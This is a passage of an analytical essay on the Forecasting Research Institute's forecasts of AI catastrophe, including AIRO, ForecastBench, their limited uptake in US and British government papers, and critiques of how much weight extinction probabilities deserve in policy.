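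AIRO's published 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is the median of four models' answers, which range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two answers average 6%, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model that also answered 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even if nothing in the world had changed. AIRO's models will change as better ones appear, so anyone who watches the dashboard for warnings needs to check whether the models' answers have changed or only the list of models.

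Harford's (2026) *Financial Times* column of 23 September, *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%. AIRO updates regularly, so the figure may have dropped in the 12 days after the launch, although the column's figure for all causes is still 8.5%. Harford sees one real advantage in AIRO. It also forecasts smaller losses of money and life, which people can observe and which might reveal something about the larger risks.

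### What the claim of parity rests on

FRI's case for consulting language models starts with ForecastBench, where it scores their forecasts against those of superforecasters. Half the questions in each round come from datasets, such as share prices or counts of armed conflict, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin. By July 2026, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them. It also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before.

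"Indistinguishable" here means that the results do not establish a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that there is none. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. FRI says that these results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead.

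The human data are also limited. They come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty. It admits that this comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It had four main objections:

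- The superforecasters' scores are two years old, while the AI systems keep improving.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their method.
- Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really questions that a database can answer. Few resemble the problems that governments bring to the company.
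- The AI systems may simply be copying the market. FRI had earlier found that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, and a cheap AI that forecasts equally well would threaten that business. Some of its evidence comes from its own clients' questions, on which it says AI hasn't matched the superforecasters, though it admits the sample is small. But FRI accepts the first objection in its own caveats, and the second fairly describes what FRI tested. FRI also has a stake, since eight weeks later it cited the parity result as grounds for trusting AIRO.

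*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculates the market scores in response to the objection about copying. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying that price would have, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the Brier Index, copying the price would score about 71, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi.

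This weakens Good Judgment's argument in one respect, because the superforecasters also had the market price, and one wrote that it looked about right. A forecast close to the price also doesn't prove that the system copied it. But the same analysis raises a more serious doubt about AIRO. FRI ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and only 51.5 without it, which is little better than coin-flip guessing. Those models had no search tools and many were older than AIRO's, so AIRO's four should do better. Still, no large market sets a price for a catastrophe in 2050, so AIRO's models won't have the information that helped the baseline models most.

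Other evidence has moved in AI's favour since the summer. Good Judgment pointed out that professional forecasters had beaten AI systems by a wide margin in Metaculus's quarterly contests, but the results *AI forecasting in 2026* reports for those contests run only to mid-2025. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms changed his mind about how close AI had come, but compared such contests to exhibition matches. It now seems reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to very good human forecasters on ordinary questions with near deadlines.

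AIRO mostly asks other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports conversations with FRI staff about what AI forecasters still can't do reliably. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the staff thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. Nobody has tested AI forecasters over decades. They have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as humans have. FRI's staff said that telling a model to assume fast progress only makes it raise all its AI-related estimates, without working out what fast progress would lead to.

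AIRO already includes some conditional questions. Each model forecasts the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and then the risk if AI does better or worse than that. If the score were at the 75th percentile of a model's own forecast, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67% instead of 0.47%. FRI's paper on AIRO also has preliminary forecasts for different policies. Given the test results, these conditional forecasts deserve less trust than the unconditional ones, and FRI is building a benchmark that should show how much less.

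Abaluck (2026), a co-author of the economic study, proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that an outside body or government agency run AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the chance of specific disasters within one, three, six and 12 months if the developer went ahead, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. Because the deadlines are short, these forecasts could be checked much sooner than AIRO's forecasts for 2050. But if no disasters happened, it would take a long time to distinguish good forecasters from complacent ones. Each forecast is also conditional on the developer going ahead, so it could be tested only if the developer did.

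## How the results reached legislators and agencies, and which official documents cite them

Regulators who adopted Abaluck's proposal would act on forecasts directly. So far, governments seem to have learned of FRI's forecasts mostly through seminars and private conversations, which leave little public record. A public body can commission a forecast, hear about it from the researchers, or cite it in a document without the forecast affecting its decisions.

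FRI's best-documented contact with legislators or agencies is a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic and budget projections for the US Congress. Two British government papers on the future of AI do not cite FRI. FRI has publicly linked only one decision to a particular set of its forecasts, and its main funder, not a government, made that decision.

### FRI's own account of its influence

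Most public information about FRI's influence comes from its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, who was defending its funding at the time. A forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction market Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that forecasting had not proved very useful and that effective altruists should stop funding it. Rosenberg replied in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, when FRI was a little over three years old. He wrote that FRI had informed the safety policies of leading AI companies, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at US and British government agencies, but could not publish most of the details. FRI has mainly shown its case studies to its funders, who judge the value of the work.

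Rosenberg heads an organisation whose funding is under attack, so he has good reason to describe its influence generously, and outsiders can't check evidence that only the funders have seen. But secrecy is normal in national security work. In the same reply, he also concedes that forecasting research has had far less impact than he hoped, and that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress has underwhelmed him.

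Some of his claims are also easier to contradict than others. He names three agencies that FRI has presented to, and any of them could deny it. When he says that FRI's work has affected important decisions, he usually doesn't name the decision or the person who made it. The claims about presentations therefore deserve more trust than those about decisions.

### Work for public bodies

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published FRI's study of AI's economic effects in its working paper series because Karger works there. This makes the study look more like official work than FRI's other studies, but Open Philanthropy paid for it and the bank does not edit its working papers. Karger and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily those of the Federal Reserve.

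The study's estimate that AI would destroy 10 million jobs comes from a survey of economists and applies only if AI progress is rapid. It is easy to misquote as an unconditional Federal Reserve forecast.

Rosenberg says FRI has completed commissioned research, but the only client he names is Coefficient Giving, a private funder. He also mentions "focused partnerships" on risks that AI companies and governments are trying to track, such as AI's contribution to biological weapons and cyberattacks. He doesn't name the partners, which may include public bodies and companies.

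### Seminars, briefings and testimony

Karger and colleagues thank attendees of a seminar at the CBO for their feedback on the economic study. Rosenberg also lists the CBO among the agencies that have heard presentations from FRI. Both statements come from FRI's side, but Karger and colleagues are unlikely to have thanked attendees in print for a seminar that never took place.

The median respondent in every group that FRI surveyed expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, while the typical medium-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters was 2.0%. Over five years, the difference would make the economy about 2.5% larger and probably raise tax revenue. The CBO projects the federal deficit, so it would want to know whether the economists had good reasons for expecting faster growth.

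The acknowledgement shows that people at the CBO commented on FRI's work, but not that the CBO changed its projections because of it. The documented influence was on FRI, since the seminar helped it improve its paper, which compares its forecasts with official ones.

The other two agencies on Rosenberg's list are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He says FRI has continuing conversations with them but gives no dates or subjects. DSIT also worked on the British government's 2026 scenarios for AI, which do not include FRI's forecasts. It is unclear whether FRI's presentation to DSIT came before or after that work. If it came before, officials knew about the forecasts when the scenarios were written. Otherwise, the omission is not evidence of what they thought of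 FRI.

On national security, Rosenberg says senior American decision-makers were interested in ForecastBench results suggesting that AI systems could match the best human forecasters within about a year if trends continued. Those results were about how well AI forecasts, not the chance of a catastrophe. The interest makes sense for agencies whose analysts make predictions for a living and which had already backed the original superforecasting tournament through IARPA. Rosenberg has also heard that decision-makers particularly want to give a forecasting system their confidential documents, which they could not easily share with a panel of outside experts.

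Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes a panel at an academic conference in June 2026, where FRI's Tetlock and Karger appeared with Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security. Kayyem now teaches at Harvard, so this was not a government briefing, but it gives some idea of what an official might want from a forecast.

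Kayyem judges disaster management by the harm it avoids. If 4,000 people die in a disaster that could have killed 100,000, she counts that as a success, though a grim one. She also said that officials spend most of their time on events that are both likely and serious, and she put rare disasters in a separate category. The XPT's extinction forecasts belong with the rare disasters, which get less of officials' time. FRI's estimate of how much two safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic is much closer to her measure of success. Even with such an estimate, she wants a person to take responsibility for the decision.

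None of Rosenberg's examples is testimony to a legislature, but he gives only a few, so this is weak evidence that FRI's forecasts have never come up in one. It is unclear whether the forecasts appear in US congressional hearings, statements to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, the 2024 House of Lords committee report on large language models, speeches by Federal Reserve officials, or papers from the OECD and the European Union.

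### Reports that FRI says cite it

Rosenberg says that the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and relevant reports by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, all cite FRI prominently. He doesn't say which editions he means or which forecasts they quote, so it is unclear whether the reports favoured the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. The citations may well exist, but this account relies on his word for them.

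A citation of an XPT extinction forecast is useful only if it states the cause, the date and the group of forecasters, and it represents the XPT fairly only if it includes both groups. Suppose one policy document reports that experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and another reports that superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The 6% covers extinction from any cause and the 0.38% covers only AI, so a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that experts thought extinction was 16 times as likely. For extinction caused by AI, the AI specialists' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'.

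It also matters who wrote the document. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official international summary of the science. Its advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in the report's November 2025 update that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. An FRI figure in the report would show that scientists advising governments thought it worth quoting, but not that a government had adopted it.

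The AI Index comes from Stanford University, so the same applies even more strongly. RAND, however, wrote its 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. If that report quotes the XPT, an American department has received the figures in a document prepared for its own use. It is probably the most interesting document to check for a citation.

A figure in such a report could also reach other governments, because governments draw on one another's summaries. The British scenarios of June 2026 cite the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, for example on AI's ability to pass professional exams in law and medicine. That claim describes what AI can already do and is not a forecast. But a forecast could reach a national government the same way, without anyone there having read FRI's work.

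### The British paper on frontier AI risks

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, has published two papers on where AI may be heading. Neither paper's reference list includes any work by FRI or Karger.

The first is the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), an annex on the most capable general-purpose AI models. GO-Science did the research between April and September 2023, drawing on more than 50 experts. It thanks Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, among others, but not Tetlock, Karger or Rosenberg. FRI released the XPT results in July 2023, so GO-Science could have used them in the last couple of months of its research. It updated the online version in April 2025, but the references still stop in 2023.

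GO-Science had doubts about the whole method. It calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and gives several reasons:

- A forecast has to make assumptions about the future and may leave out relevant factors, such as regulation, public acceptance or the effect of combining several AI systems.
- The experts who make forecasts can come from too narrow a pool.
- Forecasts often put technological progress too high or too low.
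- Surveys about AI use different questions and definitions, and some suffer from small samples, poor design or selection bias.

GO-Science also thinks that numbers are more useful when they come with qualitative insight. The XPT did well here because FRI collected participants' reasons along with their forecasts. It did less well on GO-Science's other points because it had only a handful of nuclear experts, recruited many participants from effective altruism, and produced forecasts that proved too low for AI and too high for climate technology.

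Despite these doubts, GO-Science did use numerical forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI. It reports that surveys between 2011 and 2022 gave a 50% chance of arrival by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. The experts it consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. It adds that some public surveys and prediction platforms expected AGI much sooner, citing Metaculus. The XPT's median dates for advanced AI, 2046 and 2060, both fall within the range GO-Science already had, so adding them would hardly have changed the text.

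The Metaculus citation also counts against Rosenberg's argument that government reports cannot easily cite evidence from ordinary forecasting platforms, because these platforms lack the experts policymakers usually rely on. In this case, officials cited the open platform and not FRI.

### What happens to a probability in official language

The summary of the UK government paper gives no number for the risk of an existential disaster. GO-Science writes that there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and that many experts see one as "highly unlikely". It defines an existential threat as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse.

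The paper also reproduces the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, which assigns each phrase a range of percentages. "Remote chance" means 0–5%, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, "unlikely" means 25–35%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95–100%. The fixed ranges address Tetlock's complaint about vague phrases. GO-Science did not translate the XPT's forecasts for 2100 into these phrases.

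| Forecast for 2100 | Group | Probability | Phrase on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | AI specialists | 3% | Remote chance |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.38% | Remote chance |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI specialists | 12% | Highly unlikely |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | Remote chance |

The disagreement about extinction disappears because both groups' forecasts fall in the lowest band, "remote chance". That band runs from zero to one in twenty, which is fine for most intelligence questions but useless for comparing estimates of very rare disasters. The disagreement about catastrophe still shows because the two forecasts happen to fall in different bands.

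Under the yardstick, GO-Science's sentence would mean that many experts put the existential risk at 10–20%, several times the XPT specialists' figure for extinction but close to their 12% for catastrophe. Neither XPT question quite matches GO-Science's definition, because a society can collapse without a tenth of the world's people dying. GO-Science may also have meant "highly unlikely" in the everyday sense, since it was reporting other people's views. Its sentence gives no date, unlike every XPT figure.

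Officials who want to pass on FRI's extinction forecasts have to print the numbers, because the standard phrases for likelihood would have led ministers to believe that everybody agreed.

### The 2026 scenarios

GO-Science's second paper, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), sets out five possible futures but explicitly leaves their likelihood outside its scope. GO-Science developed the scenarios with DSIT and the AI Security Institute. Departments across the British government have used an earlier set from 2023 to test their policies, and GO-Science wants the new set to become a shared baseline for planning. The paper is not a statement of policy, but it is probably more likely to shape British planning than any forecast.

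GO-Science justifies its preference for scenarios by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, where people do not even know the range of possible outcomes. It holds that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve deep uncertainty. Scenarios are meant to help by showing whether a policy would hold up in very different futures.

GO-Science's method for building the original scenarios shows why they shouldn't be read as forecasts. It started with five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and chose two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, it separated job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and replaced one scenario.

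Because the experts voted for variety, an unlikely scenario could be chosen for being different from the others. Nothing in the method supports giving each of the five scenarios about a one-in-five chance, but an official who sees them described at about equal length could easily do so.

GO-Science groups its scenarios under three paths for AI by 2030. Karger and colleagues asked economists, for FRI, how likely three similar paths were, which nearly fills the gap. The last column gives the economists' average answers.

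| GO-Science's path | GO-Science's scenarios | FRI's nearest scenario | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Moderate: AI can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that take a person five days | 47.4% |
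| Progress takes off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% |

An official could not copy the last column directly into the British paper, because FRI's rapid scenario requires robots that can help in any home or factory, while GO-Science defines its paths by cognitive tasks alone. Someone who expects highly capable software but limited robots might choose "moderate" on FRI's list and "take-off" on GO-Science's. FRI's forecasters also had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, even if they expected a mixture.

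FRI's question also does not cover the differences between the two scenarios within a path. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both assume that AI progress slows, but they differ in how many people lose their jobs and how well security measures work. For GO-Science's purposes, those differences matter as much as the speed of progress, and officials would need new forecasts to cover them.

GO-Science leaves out the probabilities but still judges likelihood, writing that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that by 2030 AI will "likely" operate with more autonomy than it does now. It cites METR for the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, from about four minutes to 12 hours, and lists Epoch AI's extrapolation of current trends to 2030 among its references. The forward-looking evidence it accepts comes from measurements, not from a panel's judgment. That choice is defensible,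 because the XPT's median forecasts were only about as accurate as extending the trend.

The summaries of the two papers also differ in tone. According to the 2023 summary, many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely. One of GO-Science's key findings in 2026 is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene. Because neither summary gives a probability, a minister who reads both can't tell whether GO-Science now thinks the danger is greater or has only changed its emphasis. LEAP avoids this problem by asking the same people the same question again.

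### Decisions that a forecast may have changed

Rosenberg's strongest claim concerns AI companies, many of which publish safety frameworks describing the tests they will run and the protections they will add as their models become more capable. He says forecasting has been particularly relevant to these frameworks, and that he believes FRI's work on biological risk and related dangers has affected important decisions. He mentions the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the efforts to track such risks, and says FRI has had substantial contact with "the relevant actors", but he doesn't say that the people who drafted the code used an FRI forecast.

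AI companies made many safety decisions in 2025 that FRI could have influenced. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12. They also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because, after testing them, the companies could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

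That explanation gives tests as the reason, not forecasts. Forecasts could still have influenced a company's earlier decision about which test results should trigger stronger protection. FRI's biosecurity study covered almost exactly this question, using a list of 13 possible AI abilities, but there is no public evidence that a company set a threshold because of it.

Commenters under Rosenberg's reply doubted that such influence would be good even if it were real. One argued that the companies' policies are not very good, or that companies ignore them when there is money to be made, so helping to write them is no great achievement. Another worried that FRI's advice had made the policies worse, because superforecasters tend to think extinction unlikely and the commenter was sure they are wrong.

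Rosenberg answered that FRI's work in this area had mostly concerned AI's contribution to biological and cyber risk, where superforecasters and experts have so far broadly agreed. The published biosecurity studies support his claim about biological risk. FRI has so far kept its work on cyber risk private, though it plans to publish some of it. Recipients of FRI's advice on these risks did not have to choose between a high forecast and a low one, as they would have with the XPT's extinction forecasts.

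Outsiders can trace only one decision from forecast to result, a call for proposals in which the private funder Open Philanthropy offered to fund better AI tests. Participants in the XPT had expected AI to reach the top of most existing standard tests within a few years. They disagreed much less about test scores than about the danger from AI, so rising scores would not settle their argument about the danger. Rosenberg says that the XPT partly inspired the call, that FRI was told so, and that the public announcement cites the tournament.

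This is good evidence that a forecast contributed to a decision, although the account comes from FRI. Open Philanthropy was also FRI's main funder, so it was more likely than a government department to read FRI's reports. Here too, the decision did not depend on choosing between superforecasters and experts, because they largely agreed on the useful finding. Scores then rose faster than either group expected, which strengthened the case for new tests, so the forecasts pointed the funder in the right direction even though they were too low.

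## How much weight governments should give the figures

Open Philanthropy could fund better AI tests without deciding whether to believe 0.38% or 3%. Governments also face choices that cost far more, or that take away something people value, such as AI models that anyone can download and run. The difference between the figures may matter a great deal for those choices, and some critics think officials should ignore both.

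### The case for explicit numbers

In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger says that people at congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the probability they are starting from. A government that does nothing about extinction from AI is also acting on an unstated estimate, as if the probability were very low, and nobody can challenge that estimate until someone writes it down.

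Karger wants to record beliefs about catastrophic risks so that people can see how those beliefs change, much as the Survey of Professional Forecasters has recorded expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison is a little generous to FRI, because inflation forecasters find out much sooner how wrong they were.

At the conference that Harvard Kennedy School described, Tetlock said that people often predict poorly and then put great confidence in the explanations they construct in hindsight. An adviser who warned of "serious potential risks" can claim to have been right whatever happens, but not if they gave a probability of 10%.

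Karger says forecasting shouldn't be the only approach, and he understands why a policymaker would hesitate to rely on a "black box number" from strangers when her own analysts can describe the mechanisms. Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who writes Telling the Future, thinks decision-makers rarely know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. He thinks they also need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so.

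### The case for ignoring forecasts of extinction

The best-known criticism of these figures is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They object to governments acting on the forecasts, but not to forecasting extinction as research, and they call the XPT the best-executed exercise of its kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a number to someone who doubts it. One way is to count how often similar events have happened. Insurers do this with car accidents, and Tetlock has argued that even a country leaving the euro belongs to some wider class, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from anything on record, because past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution can't show whether people will build a superintelligent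 AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of historical cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and from these they can work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT agreed about asteroids but disagreed about AI, which fits this explanation.

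That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that after months of trying to persuade each other in the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. They also read the forecasters' written reasons and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

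Their strongest argument is political. A liberal state, they say, should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models owes the companies and users who lose by it a good reason, and the median of other people's hunches is a poor one. They add that officials may not grasp what the number means anyway. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

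Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but as one reader pointed out, this is itself a forecast about an event with no precedent. If the evidence can't support an estimate of 3%, it is hard to see how it supports their claim. They would reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is respectable, but adopting it is a choice about who bears the risk of a mistake, and people who would die in a catastrophe haven't agreed to that risk either.

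In the essay, Narayanan still supports forecasting benchmark scores and economic effects, because such outcomes occur often enough to show who predicts them well. He co-wrote the 2025 paper on LEAP, whose early waves consisted mostly of questions on such subjects.

### Planning without probabilities

The third position is found in the British scenario papers, which describe several futures without estimating how likely each is. An official who takes this view prefers a policy that does tolerably in all of them. XPT forecasters made large errors in opposite directions on AI scores and hydrogen, so it makes sense to choose a plan that doesn't depend on their being right.

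Kayyem similarly advises officials to assume that a disaster will come. Backup power for hospitals is worth having whether the threat is an AI system, a hostile government or a storm. But an approach based on limiting harm is of little use against extinction.

Leaving out probabilities is also harder than it looks. Whoever chooses the scenarios has already judged which futures are likely enough to include, usually without stating the cut-off. Nobody writes a scenario about an alien invasion, for example, because everyone thinks it too unlikely. Scenarios are a poor guide to how much to spend, too. They may show that a testing agency would be useful in four futures out of five, but not whether its budget should be $10 million or $10 billion.

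### From months to decades

A superforecaster's record is evidence about AI in 2100 only if the skill carries over to that question. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. No one would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

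Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show who is good at forecasting very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. She does worse only on the roughly one question in a hundred where the true probability is under 1%. Her average Brier score penalty is about 0.00003 on those questions, or 0.0000003 across all questions, and luck moves scores by far more than that. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead, or a hundred million under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

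The trillion figure depends on the test's design, in which two forecasters answer different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A researcher who suspected a forecaster of exaggerating small risks would ask only about rare events. If the forecaster said 1% on 300 unrelated questions and none of the events happened, the chance of that under her own forecasts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions could therefore reveal the exaggeration. But they would have to be about events like bank failures and dam collapses, so the result would show how she treats rare events in general, not whether she understands AI.

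There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Astral Codex Ten describes a single study of 25-year forecasts as the only encouraging evidence, and nobody can yet run a similar study of extinction forecasts. The XPT's short-run results don't support either group's figure over the other's.

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that forecasting AI from past frequencies may work less well than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, although the reverse is true in most fields. Others say that AI abilities all rise together, so four years of forecasts that were too low could amount to one piece of bad luck. If the second group is right, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk needs less correction than the errors in their test-score forecasts suggest.

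### Percentages or odds

Comparing 0.38% with 3% assumes that people mean such numbers literally, and they may not. FRI tested this assumption on the public. In its main survey, 912 college graduates answered in percentages, and their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI.

In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample the questions in a different form. It showed them ten example probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

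| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | The same figure as odds | Median when asked for odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

No change in the evidence about AI could account for this. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the form of the answer and added examples at the same time, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The medians fell close to the example about the presidency, which suggests that people chose their answers by comparison with the examples. A reader of FRI's announcement proposed separating the effects by giving some people examples of tiny probabilities written as percentages, and others examples of fairly common events, such as rolling a five, written as odds.

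An FRI employee, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' answers by a factor of 10,000, the two medians would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the gap between them would almost disappear.

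A shift that large seems unlikely for the superforecasters. They gave 0.01% for extinction from an engineered pathogen and about 0.004% for natural causes such as asteroids, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from using very small numbers. But FRI's announcement reports no version of the test on superforecasters or experts, and a shift of five or ten times would matter.

AI's share of the total extinction risk estimated by the public was similar in both formats, at about two-fifths when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. Officials can therefore trust the answers more for ranking AI among other dangers than for judging how large the danger is, but a cost-benefit calculation depends on the size.

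### A million deaths or 800 million

In June 2026, headlines could have said that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20%. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise. Between September and November 2025, they put three rounds of questions to 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from a list that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain.

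For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapon design. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even if progress is rapid.

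Most of the contradiction comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. FRI's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

| Forecasters | What counts | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-list study, mean expert, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable social harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
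| LEAP, median expert | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP, median expert | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2050 | 1% (slow progress) to 5% (rapid) |
| LEAP, median expert | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.08% (slow) to 1% (rapid) |
| XPT, median superforecaster | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.01% |

The LEAP rows are the best evidence that the definition matters this much, because the same panel answered both questions in the same survey. Its forecast for 2050 was 12 to 62 times as high for the smaller harm as for the larger one. LEAP's experts also thought that if the smaller event ever happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, which implies a probability of roughly 30% by then. That is fairly close to what Saeri and colleagues found for some of their risks by 2030.

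The $100 billion threshold probably accounts for much of the probability that experts gave to catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed the threshold if AI caused all the losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. They warn that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, and that a permanent dictatorship might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophe, which is easier to imagine as a collapse of democracy than as a million deaths.

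Definitions don't fully explain why Saeri and colleagues' figures differ from FRI's. Saeri and colleagues report means, which in surveys like these tend to be higher than the medians FRI reports. Their experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one, and specialists in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The 18 risk categories overlap, so one disaster could count under several, and their probabilities can't simply be combined. Treating the risks as independent would turn a 10% chance of each into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say explicitly that they did not estimate this overall chance.

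Unlike a bare extinction forecast, their study gives officials an estimate of what action would achieve. With "pragmatic" precautions by companies and governments, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. However, the experts had only a one-sentence description of those precautions, so each may have imagined a different set of policies.

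A government has no reason to adopt FRI's threshold just because FRI chose it. A million deaths would be among the worst events in most countries' histories, and a health ministry should plan for it even if that falls below the threshold. Anyone who quotes these figures should print the definition next to the number.

### One figure, two figures or a choice

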